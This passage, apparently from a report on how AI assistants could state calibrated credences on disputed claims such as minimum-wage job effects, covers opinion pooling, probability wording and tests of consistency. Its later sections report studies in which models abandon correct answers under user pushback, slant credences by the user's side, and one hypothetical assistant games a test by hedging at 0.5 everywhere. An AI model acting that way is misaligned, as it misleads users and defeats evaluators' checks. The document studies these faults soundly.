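logit(p) = logit(p₁) + … + logit(pₙ) − (n − 1) logit(s)

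The shared evidence enters the sum n times, once through each source, so the formula subtracts it n − 1 times. For three sources at 0.75, the combined credence depends heavily on how much they share:

| Credence from the shared evidence alone | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (no shared evidence pointing either way) | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 (nothing else behind any source) | 0.75 |

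In the last row, three sources provide exactly as much information as one. Something similar happens with numerical estimates. If the errors of three equally good sources have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is as informative as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent sources.

Dietrich's simplest formula assumes that everyone agrees on s, the credence that the shared evidence supports, but people in a dispute about confidence don't. Suppose the developer decides that the shared evidence is the meta-analysis, sets s at 0.95 and combines the original credences of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.70. The answer is 0.13, lower than any of the three. If an economist has read the literature and still says 0.55, the formula treats her as having powerful private evidence against job loss, when she has none and simply thinks the studies are weaker than the meta-analysis makes them look. Dietrich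 proposes having people state separately what credence the shared evidence supports, and pooling those statements first. Without them, the developer should average the log-odds and accept that this may leave some evidence out.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, measure how much evidence geometric pooling leaves out. Suppose two people with the same starting views each toss the same coin 100 times, and one sees 70 heads and the other 30. The geometric mean of their opinions about the coin's bias is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This reflects the correct proportion of heads, but only 100 tosses' worth of evidence when there were 200 tosses.

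Multiplying is worse if the sources consult each other repeatedly. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two people toss a coin once each, multiply their opinions together, then toss and multiply again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice. They end up with the opinion they should have after two heads in six tosses, though they saw only one head in four. Multiplying the opinions of economists who have read last year's panel report, which cited the previous survey, counts shared evidence repeatedly in the same way.

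### What disagreement between equals requires

Averaging with equal weights has a philosophical defence as well as a statistical one. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers someone who disagrees with a friend about a question such as whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. They have the same evidence, and she considers the friend as good at judging such questions as she is. Elga defends the equal weight view, on which she should give the friend's assessment the same weight as her own. Otherwise she could reasonably conclude that she is the better judge just by noting each disagreement and assuming that the friend had made most of the mistakes. The philosopher David Christensen has defended much the same policy.

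Under the equal weight view, a developer assessing the jobs claim shouldn't mark down Neumark because his count favours job loss, or Dube because his doesn't. The view gives much less guidance on who counts as an equal, and Elga explicitly offers no answer to how we should rate advisers. He also discusses an objection he calls spinelessness. Some of one's equals disagree on almost any controversial question, so the view seems to require suspending judgement about nearly everything interesting. Elga thinks it doesn't require this. Such a requirement would be less embarrassing for an AI system than for a person with convictions, but an assistant that gave a credence of 0.5 to every disputed claim would be useless.

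The main rival to splitting the difference is the "total evidence view" that Kelly (2010) defends in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*. He grants that splitting the difference looks right in simple cases. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour her own. But experts, unlike thermometers, weigh evidence. Suppose the studies really support a credence of 0.3, and one economist reads them correctly while another misreads them and ends at 0.9. Equal weight moves both to 0.6, so the misreading counts as much as the correct reading simply because someone held it. On Kelly's view, the reasonable credence depends on the studies as well as on who believes what, and the economist who read them correctly may move less.

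Kelly's objection is a good reason not to base the reference credence on opinions alone when a method can be tested. Applying it is harder, because someone must decide which reading of the evidence is correct. Neumark and Shirley and Dube and Zipperer wrote the two big reviews of the minimum-wage literature, and both pairs say they aren't judging between conflicting studies. The model could decide for itself, but Section 6 gave little reason to trust it to do so. A workable compromise is to weight the rival readings equally until a test of the evidence counts against one, and then to reduce its weight or drop it, however many economists hold it.

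Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes the equal weight view must, by its own standard, lower her confidence in it, because many philosophers reject it. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which all members of a group adopt as their own belief, from a compromise, which they use only when acting for the group. A reference credence is a compromise, so a developer can avoid Weatherson's problem by adopting equal weighting as a policy that rival camps could accept, without holding that rationality requires it.

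Kelly also rejects the uniqueness thesis, which says that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in a claim. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other slightly lower, who each regard the other as reasonable, and he sees no reason for either to move. If he is right, a range of credences can completely and correctly describe what the studies support. Otherwise, a range means only that we don't know which credence is right. The developer would publish the same range either way, but would have more hope of narrowing it by thinking harder about the studies it already has if the uniqueness thesis is true.

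### Whether a credence can be a range

Philosophers also dispute whether a reasonable person's credence can be a range. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that it can, and that weak or ambiguous evidence often calls for one. The usual example is that writing 0.5 for both a coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias hides the difference in what one knows. Defenders of ranges add that single-number credences can imply knowledge one doesn't have. Someone who gives exactly 0.5 to each of a thousand unrelated claims she knows nothing about, and treats them as independent, must be over 99% sure that between 450 and 550 are true.

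Elga argued the opposite in a 2010 paper. Suppose that someone's credence in the strong version of the meat claim (a reduction in deaths of at least 5%) runs from 0.2 to 0.7, and that she gets two offers in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Bet A has an average payoff of +$10 at a credence of 0.2 and −$2.50 at 0.7. Bet B's average payoff is −$5 at 0.2 and +$7.50 at 0.7. Neither bet is favorable across her whole range, so she may refuse both, even though taking both guarantees $5. Elga concludes that no good rule connects ranges to choices, and that credences should be single numbers. Defenders of ranges reply with rules that consider the bets together, and the dispute continues.

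Elga's argument is about agents who place bets, so it doesn't rule out publishing a range as the reference credence, though it does apply to the people who read that range. The café owner has to decide whether to hire, and a range alone may leave her without advice, so the developer should also record a central number.

Each end of a range also needs a reason behind it, because an extremely wide range barely narrows with new evidence. If new studies should add 2 to the log-odds, a range from 0.2 to 0.8 narrows to 0.65 to 0.97, but a range from 0.001 to 0.999 narrows only to 0.007 to 0.9999. A range that includes every conceivable starting point would never narrow.

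### Four ways to state the result

The developer could publish a single number, a range, a report of which experts hold which views, or a number with a grade for the certainty of the evidence. The table shows each option with illustrative figures, which are derived in the worked examples below.

| Output | Jobs claim, weak version | Meat claim, weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.7 | 0.8 |
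| Range | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.6 to 0.95 |
| Who holds what | Neumark and Shirley: most estimates show job loss. Dube and Zipperer: losses cancel about 13% of the earnings gain | The 2019 panel: low certainty, carry on as before. Its Harvard critics: moderate evidence of harm |
| Number with grade | 0.7, with no accepted grade | 0.8, "low" or "moderate" depending on the scheme |

A single number is easy to use and may be all someone needs if she must decide today, but it hides the dispute. A credence of 0.8 on the meat claim could mean that every epidemiologist is at 0.8, or that half are at 0.65 and half at 0.95. The difference matters to anyone who could wait for better evidence, and to a user who later meets an epidemiologist at 0.65 and concludes that the system misled her. A single number also gives whoever picked it a lot of influence that users may not notice.

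The report of who holds which view is accurate and hard to call biased, but it gives the reader no likelihood. The two statements about jobs can both be true, and the entry on meat mixes grades with advice.

Adding a certainty grade to a credence may lead readers to discount weak studies twice. The 0.8 on the meat claim already includes a discount for weak studies, but a reader who sees "0.8, low certainty" may lower it again, to 0.6 or so. The grade for meat is also disputed, and the jobs claim has none. A range would be more useful because it shows, in the same units as the credence, how far the credence might move if the weak studies turned out to be wrong.

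Readers learn almost nothing from a range as wide as 0.2 to 0.7, which is the range for the strong version of the meat claim. This is partly due to the choice of claim. A neighbouring claim often has a narrow range, and the system can offer that one alongside. People can also quote only the end of a range that suits them, as when an employers' group quotes 0.95 and a union quotes 0.45 from the same page. Publishing the central number and the reason for each end makes this harder to get away with. On balance, a range with a central number is the best output for both running claims, and a single number is better wherever the sources nearly agree.

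### A procedure

The developer can most easily avoid double counting by taking from each source the one part of the calculation it supplies well and combining those parts, instead of averaging the sources' headline credences.

1. Fix the wording, then bring every source up to the same date. Elga has a useful rule for advisers who lack some of one's information, which is to ask what they would think if they had it. For a 2013 poll, that means estimating how the panel's answer would change in the light of later studies, or leaving the poll out.
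2. Choose the source that leads. A consensus statement leads if it covers the claim, uses terms with a numerical meaning and has no comparably qualified rival. Otherwise a meta-analysis leads if it pools the right quantity, gives similar credences under rival admission rules and has no serious unmeasured bias. If neither qualifies, the meta-analysis supplies the estimate and an expert survey supplies the missing judgement, such as the size of a shared bias.
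3. Use the model's own reading to repeat the arithmetic and look for errors. It leads only where no other source exists and it meets the conditions in Section 6.
4. List the defensible readings of the evidence, one for each answer to a disputed choice that no test has settled, and work out the credence under each.
5. If the credences all lie within 0.1 of each other, publish their average as a single number. If they don't, publish the range from lowest to highest, with the average as the central number. If the range is wider than 0.4, add a neighbouring claim on which the readings come closer together.

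The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 are choices. The last step uses a linear average because the readings rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. If the survey in the second step collects many experts' judgements of the same bias, a developer can pool them on the log-odds scale.

Listing one reading per disputed choice stops a partisan from shifting the result by adding variants of a favored reading. Three extra variants of a reading with a credence of 0.95 would raise the central number for the jobs claim from 0.71 to 0.81 without any new evidence.

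### The jobs claim

No consensus statement exists, and the meta-analyses fail the test of rival rules for admitting studies. The estimates therefore come from the meta-analyses, but the allowance for error that the studies share should come from a survey. Nobody has run that survey, so the table uses the invented value of 0.15 from Section 4, along with that section's standard errors and its value of 0.25 for variation between states.

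| Reading of the literature | Average effect below 0 | Average effect below −0.4 | New state below 0 | New state below −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of published studies, −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Mean of the same studies, −0.25 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Broad low-wage groups, +0.02 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Median halved for publication bias, −0.065 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
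| Central number | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The illustrative reference credence for the weak version is therefore 0.45 to 0.95, centred on about 0.7. That range is more than 0.4 wide, so the system should add the strong version, for which all four readings are 0.17 or lower. An answer could say that such rises probably lead to some job losses on average, that this is far from settled, and that losses large enough to cancel 40% of the earnings gain are unlikely. For the café owner, who asks about one state, the ranges are 0.47 to 0.80 for some loss and 0.08 to 0.31 for a loss beyond the −0.4 line.

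The list leaves out the large restaurant job losses that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reported in 2026 because the jobs claim covers workers in every industry. Neumark and Shirley themselves argue that low-wage industries are less informative about low-skilled workers. In their data, 64.5% of the estimates for such industries are negative, against 79.2% overall. The argument about dividing by population, however, would affect every reading that uses the method. No test has settled it, so strictly it belongs on the list as soon as someone can say how much it would change estimates for all affected workers.

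Doubling the allowance for shared error to 0.30 would lower the first entry in the table from 0.80 to 0.67.

### The meat claim

The rival panels disagree about how good the evidence is, so a consensus statement can't be the lead source, and the cohort studies share a bias that nobody has measured. The relative risk of 0.93 comes from the meta-analysis, and an estimate of the bias should come from a survey. Until one is available, the first row below uses the critic's estimate from Section 3 that zero percentage points of the apparent benefit come from other healthy habits, and the last row uses the sympathiser's estimate of six. The middle row assumes three. Each estimate has an uncertainty of plus or minus three points.

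| Share of the benefit due to other habits | Any reduction in deaths | At least 5% | At least 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Three points | 0.82 | 0.43 | Under 0.01 |
| Six points | 0.61 | 0.20 | Under 0.01 |
| Central number | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The illustrative reference credences keep the Section 3 ranges of 0.6 to 0.95 for the weak version, now centred on about 0.8, and 0.2 to 0.7 for the strong one. The last column supports a firmer claim, because even a reader who attributes nothing to confounding thinks a reduction of 15% or more very unlikely. An answer could say that eating three fewer servings a week probably lowers the risk of early death a little, that experts can't agree whether the reduction reaches 5%, and that it almost certainly isn't large.

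### When to change the figure

The developer should run the procedure again when new evidence changes the log-odds of any reading by 0.5 or more. A change of 0.5 would move a credence of 0.70 to 0.79 or 0.59. The developer has to add up the changes between runs, since ten studies that each move the log-odds by 0.1 would otherwise never trigger a revision. A lower threshold would make the answers change with every working paper, and a higher one would leave them out of date.

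Settling a disputed choice should also trigger a revision, and doing so may matter more than any number of new studies. Suppose economists showed that workers do leave states that raise their minimum wage, and that correcting for this lowers every elasticity by 0.1. The range for the weak jobs claim would move to between 0.69 and 0.99, centred on 0.86. For the meat claim, epidemiologists could look at deaths that diet can't plausibly affect, such as accidents. If people who eat little meat also had 6% fewer fatal accidents, it would be hard to defend the view that their other habits explain none of the difference in deaths, and the credence would fall towards 0.6.

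Retractions, corrected data and a properly designed survey should trigger a revision of the reference credence. A new official guideline or an open letter should do so only if it comes with new evidence. If a new model version produces a different estimate from the same studies, the developer should find the cause before changing the published figure.

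## Writing the credence into answers and testing that it holds

A restaurant owner asks an AI system how a coming 15% rise in her state's minimum wage will affect jobs. In Section 7's illustrative figures, the credence in some job loss in a single state runs from 0.47 to 0.80, centred on 0.63, and the credence in a loss beyond the −0.4 line is 0.17. The system should put these numbers into sentences that leave her with roughly the same credences.

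### What readers hear in "likely"

Words alone convey credence poorly, even among professionals. In 1951 the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later ran that office, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Publishing a scale of probability terms is not enough to make readers interpret them as intended. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its table of meanings. A later study by Budescu's group in 24 countries and 17 languages found the same pattern. Printing the numerical range next to the term in the sentence brought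 readers' interpretations closer to the intended ones.

This pull towards the middle matters for both versions of the jobs claim. If the system tells the owner that large losses are "unlikely", meaning 0.17, and she takes it to mean 0.35, she will plan as if their probability were about twice the reference credence.

Readers can also misunderstand percentages. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day, and New York was the only city where a majority chose the forecasters' meaning. A reader could likewise take "a 65% chance of job losses" to mean that 65% of jobs will go, so the answer has to state what the percentage refers to.

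Admitting uncertainty may reduce readers' trust less than developers might fear. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. The drop came mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numeric range. However, the ranges in these experiments were around estimates of quantities. A range of probabilities ("between 45% and 80%") is less familiar to readers, so the result may not carry over.

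These results suggest giving a number with a word beside it, adding the range, and saying what would have to happen for the claim to be true. The answer should also state the chance that the claim is false, because Zhang and colleagues found in the experiment described in Section 1 that models gave different advice when the same probability was worded as a gain or as a loss, and people are prone to the same error. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points avoids implying more precision than the method in Section 7 can support.

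### Why the model should not choose its own hedges

The developer could instead let the model pick its own words. Its "probably" might express a different level of confidence than ours, but if that level were always the same, the developer could learn it and translate the word.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and taking the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged the confidence of all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, that model's "I think" would stand for 0.75.

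The table shows results for four of the models. An error of 0.22 means the value learned for a phrase differed from the model's actual confidence by 22 points on average. Rank agreement is 1 if the phrases come in the same order of confidence on every set of questions, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Error on similar questions | Error on a different set | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without unhedged sentences |
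|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The confidence a model's hedging phrases stand for is fairly stable within one kind of question and less so across kinds. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an error of 0.11 within one kind and 0.26 across kinds. Different phrases, such as a model's "perhaps" and "probably", often stood for nearly the same confidence. As the last column shows, most of the agreement in ranking came from whether a model hedged, though the smallest model was an odd exception.

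This experiment measures a model's confidence by how often it repeats the same answer, so even a model with a perfectly stable code would not solve the developer's problem. A model that answers "minimum wages cost jobs" ten times out of ten counts as fully confident, whatever the studies support. The developer should therefore keep the wording of the sentence that states the credence fixed and let the model write the rest of the answer around it.

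### One credence for a restaurant owner and a union organiser

Suppose a union organiser in the same state asks the same question as the restaurant owner. The owner could get this answer:

> I'd plan for your wage bill first, because people who now earn slightly more than the new minimum will probably expect a rise too. There is about a 65% chance that, three years from now, the state will have fewer low-paid workers employed than it would have had without the increase. Reasonable readings of the research put that chance anywhere from 45% to 80%. Job losses big enough to cancel 40% of the workers' extra pay are unlikely (about a 15% chance). You can't tell from these statewide estimates whether your own restaurant will need fewer shifts. That depends on how many of your staff earn less than the new minimum and how your customers respond to higher prices.

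The organiser could get this one:

> Your lowest-paid members stand to gain most, and some who earn just above the new minimum may also gain. There is about a 65% chance that the increase leaves fewer low-paid workers employed in the state three years from now than there would have been without it, though reasonable readings of the research range from 45% to 80%. Losses big enough to cancel 40% of the workers' extra pay are unlikely (about a 15% chance). It would help to ask members about their hours as well as their jobs, since an employer can cut shifts without laying anyone off.

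The three middle sentences are the same in both answers, and the rest differs because the two people have different decisions to make. Neither answer puts "only" or "as much as" before a figure, because those words would make an accurate figure seem smaller or larger.

The text around the number can also affect how likely a reader thinks the outcome is. If the owner's answer had four paragraphs about restaurants that closed, she might come away thinking job losses are 90% likely despite having read "65%". A developer can check for this by blanking out the figures, giving the remaining text to a group of readers and asking how likely they think job losses are. Readers of the two versions needn't reach 65%, since the number is missing, but their estimates should be close to each other.

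### A test of the written answer

The test asks about one claim in many ways and checks whether the credence that comes out stays put.

1. Write a neutral prompt, prompts from each side of the dispute, and prompts that apply pressure, all about exactly the same claim.
2. Run each prompt many times in fresh conversations.
3. Have a reader, or a separate model, record the credence that each answer conveys. The reader must not see the prompt or the reference credence.
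4. Measure how far each answer falls outside the reference range, and the gap between the answers given to opposite sides.

If the reference range runs from L to U and an answer conveys c, the distance is L − c when c is below the range, c − U when it is above, and zero when it is inside. Suppose the range is 0.6 to 0.8, and a system conveys 0.72 for the neutral prompt, 0.55 for the union side and 0.85 for the employer side. The last two answers fall outside the range, and the gap between them is 0.30. The first row of the table shows this system, and the other rows show three more invented ones.

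| System | Neutral | Union side | Employer side | Largest distance from range | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.02 |

System A's distances are only 0.05 each, but its gap is 1.5 in log-odds, three times the change in evidence that Section 7 proposed as the trigger for revising the reference. System B stays within the range but still slants its answers. System C treats everyone alike but is wrong about the claim, at least by the reference. Only System D passes, so a developer needs a limit on both measures.

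A single run for each side can't distinguish slant from noise. If a system's answers to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, two single answers will differ by about 0.09 on average even when the user's side has no effect. With 20 runs for each side, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.025, which is small enough to detect the slant in system B.

Testers should also spread the runs over weeks, because a chatbot that searches the web can change its answer overnight when a different page comes up. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, includes consistency over time and across different ways of asking among its criteria. The charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but it found a handful of clear inconsistencies.

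Some test prompts should imply the user's side without stating it. The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots this way in December 2025 with two invented users, one of whom seemed to distrust science. Grok and ChatGPT treated the two differently, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). Meta AI recommended much the same sources to both, and ChatGPT added a warning where it recommended climate sceptics, as Common Dreams (2025) reported. The test should also cover recommendations, because a system can give everyone "65%" and then send users on opposing sides to rival think tanks.

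Telling a model to answer in a role can also change its answers. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) compared models' answers with statements about impacts from the climate panel's 2023 synthesis report. The models often overestimated the impacts, and did so more when told to answer as a climate scientist. The equivalent prompt for the jobs claim is "answer as a labour economist". The developer should also record whether each answer is too high or too low, because errors that all go in one direction are a different fault from errors scattered in both.

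Tests of whether the credence holds under pressure should distinguish pushback from new evidence. If a user only says "I don't think that's right", the credence should not move, because the user has offered no evidence. A new working paper is some evidence, but the system can't rerun Section 7's procedure in the middle of a chat, and it may not be able to tell whether the paper is real. It can give the reference credence, say that this credence predates the paper, and explain whether the paper's result would raise or lower it if the result holds up. Penalising that explanation in a test would train the system to ignore evidence.

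### What pressure does to the answers

Two studies from 2026 applied pressure on a large scale, both using climate science, where panels have published the reference.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from the last two US National Climate Assessments. The assessments' authors had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and the models had to pick the right rating. The models saw either the claim alone, the claim with a summary of the evidence, the claim and summary with a list of research gaps, or all of these with the authors' explanation of their confidence. Each version came with a neutral question or one of three kinds of user pressure, for 16 conditions in all. The user either claimed to know the field and stated a wrong rating,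 doubted the right rating, or cited researchers who disagreed with the right rating. The wrong rating was always at the far end of the scale.

Koneru and colleagues also scored the probabilities that each model put on the four ratings, using the ranked probability score. With the ratings in order and y the position of the correct one,

RPS = Σₖ (p₁ + … + pₖ − [y ≤ k])², for k from 1 to 3,

where the bracket is 1 if y ≤ k and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose the right rating is "high", the second of the four. A model that gives the ratings 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.11. One that is certain of "medium" scores 1, and one that is certain of "low" scores 2. The score therefore punishes a model more for moving two steps towards the user than for moving one, which an ordinary count of right answers would miss.

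The table gives the share of correct ratings for four models. Every column of figures after the first comes from the condition in which the user cited other researchers.

| Model | Neutral, claim only | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | With authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
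| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

For the first two models, more evidence mostly increased resistance. For the other two, the evidence summary reduced resistance, and the list of research gaps reduced it further. Koneru and colleagues suggest that isolated statements of uncertainty give a model room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favor. A balanced summary of the minimum-wage dispute may therefore not be enough to make a system hold its position. The summary needs to come with the credence and the reason for each end of the range.

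The results in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because the authors' explanation uses the standard terms for their confidence. These models often had the answer in front of them and still got four or five out of ten wrong. The largest Qwen model tested, with 32 billion parameters, reached 66.5% in the same condition. Larger models weren't consistently better, either. With the claim alone, two small Gemma models fell to 0% under this kind of pressure, but an even smaller one and the larger ones did not.

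Part of the effect may be obedience, because the pressure prompts ended with "Please rate it accordingly". A model that follows this as an instruction hasn't necessarily been talked out of its judgement. The study also used one message per conversation and one subject, and tested no models near the frontier.

The second study used stronger models and longer arguments. UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya on 16 November 2026. The study took 15 models that had answered questions about established climate science correctly and disputed their answers, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with invented evidence, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). All 15 models gave way, whether users posed as sceptics, policy advisers or climate scientists. Their accuracy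 fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Down To Earth's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*.

The models made about 80% of these concessions as soon as the user first objected. Some coverage, such as Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*, turned this into a claim that models abandon correct facts eight times out of ten when a user mildly disagrees. But if accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points and 80% of that drop came at the first objection, mild disagreement overturned roughly 25 to 28 correct answers in every hundred.

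That is still a large effect for a sentence that contains no evidence. According to a Russian account, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), accuracy did not change when users only stated an identity. These models would therefore have passed slant tests that vary only who the user claims to be, so the tests also need to include the user's argument.

According to the same account, a single model gave different answers to nearly half the questions in the language part of the study depending on the language of the question. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. A restaurant owner who asks in Spanish should get the same 65% as one who asks in English, so the neutral prompt needs translations.

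The UNESCO test scores an answer as kept or abandoned, which suits a settled fact such as the main cause of climate change. If a system's credence in the jobs claim fell from 0.70 to 0.55 after two objections, the test would still score the answer as kept, and only a measure of the credence would detect the drop.

### How a test can mislead

A system can match the reference credence because it saw it in training, and the history of one climate test shows how hard this is to rule out. In 2023 the best models correctly identified about 47% of the confidence labels in CLIMATEX, the dataset from Section 3, and were overconfident on findings that the panel held with low or medium confidence. On the UNESCO report's version of this task, judging how confident climate scientists are in the panel's findings, flagship models got about 78% right and the smallest open models 47%, according to *ИИ теряет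 до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате*. Better models surely explain some of the flagship models' higher score, but the panel's reports and the dataset have also been public for years, so the models may have trained on them.

The same will happen to any reference credence that a developer publishes, as it should. The test can distinguish recall from understanding by changing a detail of the claim. On the critic's reading in Section 7, the credence that eating three fewer servings of red meat a week cuts deaths by at least 5% is 0.68. If the effect is proportional, the credence that eating one fewer serving does so is about 0.04. A system that gives nearly the same figure for both has learned the number without understanding the claim it applies to.

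An assistant can appear calibrated by hedging. If it calls the evidence mixed on every disputed topic and conveys 0.5 each time, its gap between sides is zero, and it never yields to pressure because it never took a position. It even passes the distance test on the weak jobs claim, because 0.5 falls within Section 7's average-effect range of 0.45 to 0.95. The developer can detect this by also measuring the distance from the central number (0.2 here) and by including claims whose reference is near 0 or 1, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, for which 0.5 clearly fails. Answers that give ranges need to be scored at both ends. "Anywhere from 20% to 95%" contains the range 0.6 to 0.8, but its ends are off by 0.40 and 0.15.

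In Koneru and colleagues' results, the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, probably shows false steadiness. Given the claim alone, it scored 54.2% both when asked neutrally and when the user cited other researchers, which makes it look like the most robust model in the study. But 53.9% of the claims were labeled "high", so a model that picked "high" for nearly every claim would score about the same whatever the user said.

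Good answers also fail when the reference is wrong, or when the test assumes a consensus that doesn't exist. In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of health answers in *BMJ Open*. They asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five areas (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for 250 answers in total. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). The weakest areas included nutrition, stem cells and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and the chatbots wrote confidently throughout, with few caveats.

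The audit tested the chatbots available in February 2025, which newer models have since replaced, and used questions meant to push them towards misinformation. Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how often ordinary users get bad answers. The scoring is a bigger obstacle for disputed claims. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the closed questions often had a single correct answer that agreed with the scientific consensus. Raters also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. That works for vaccines, but if a question asked whether eating less red meat prevents early death, the chatbot's grade would depend on which raters the journal had recruited. A rater who sided with the Harvard critics could mark "the evidence is very uncertain" as false balance, while one who sided with the 2019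 panel could mark "yes, it does" as overclaiming.

The developer's reference may also be wrong. If the evidence supports 0.9 and the published range is 0.6 to 0.8, the test scores an answer of 0.7 above the better answer of 0.9. The developer should report the gap between sides separately, because measuring it requires no reference and it stays meaningful while economists argue about the range.

The last risk is finding false patterns when searching the answers after the test. A developer might ask a language model which kinds of user get a lower credence, and it might propose groups such as people who mention strikes or people who write in capitals. If it tries 40 such patterns and none is real, about two will pass the usual 5% test by luck. Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). When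 they let language models propose patterns in another model's behaviour without a statistical correction, often between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

Their simplest remedy uses half the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them against fresh answers, then applies a filter that allows for the number of patterns tried. This cut the share of false patterns to about the 10% they had aimed for, but it also missed about a third of the true ones. They designed a second method to recover some of those. For a reference credence, the easier precaution is to name the sides, the pressure and the limits on distance and gap before running the test, and to leave anything that turns up afterwards for the next round.

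## Who chooses the source, and how the choice can be challenged

The central number for the weak jobs claim in Section 7 is 0.71, the average of four readings of the studies. Without the reading based on broad low-wage groups, it would be 0.80, and the low end of the range would rise from 0.45 to 0.66. Without the reading based on the mean estimate, it would be 0.64, and the high end would fall from 0.95 to 0.80. Either omission would be easy to defend, and the tests in Section 8 wouldn't detect it because they take the reference as given. So it matters who chooses the readings and how others can challenge that choice.

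### Six candidates

| Candidate | What it controls today | Its interest in the answer | How a mistake would surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, published rules, default answers | Sales, lawsuits, its owners' politics | Outside audits and complaints |
| Operator | Instructions inside its own product | Its product or its cause | Users comparing it with other products |
| User | The question, and any perspective requested openly | Being right, but also feeling right | Hardly ever, since nobody else sees the chat |
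| Government | Its purchases, official advice, the law | Credit or blame for its policies | Courts, journalists, elections |
| Expert body | Its own statements and grades | The standing of its field and methods | Rival experts, then the next edition |
| Public process | Advice on values, in a few trials | Participants' own politics and pay | No routine exists yet |

Nobody will ever observe whether the jobs claim was true, so a mistake here means a bad input, such as a study placed in the wrong column or a missing reading. Critics can find such mistakes only if the chooser publishes its inputs.

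Developers can correct a mistake quickly once they accept that they made it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's own rules. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But a credence that is 0.1 too high is harder for users to spot than flattery.

Expert bodies take longer, but their decisions are easier to trace. The IPCC's 2007 assessment claimed, without a sound basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The panel acknowledged the error in January 2010 and in 2011 adopted a written procedure for handling alleged errors. Outsiders could trace the mistake because the report cited its source for the date.

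### What the developers have published

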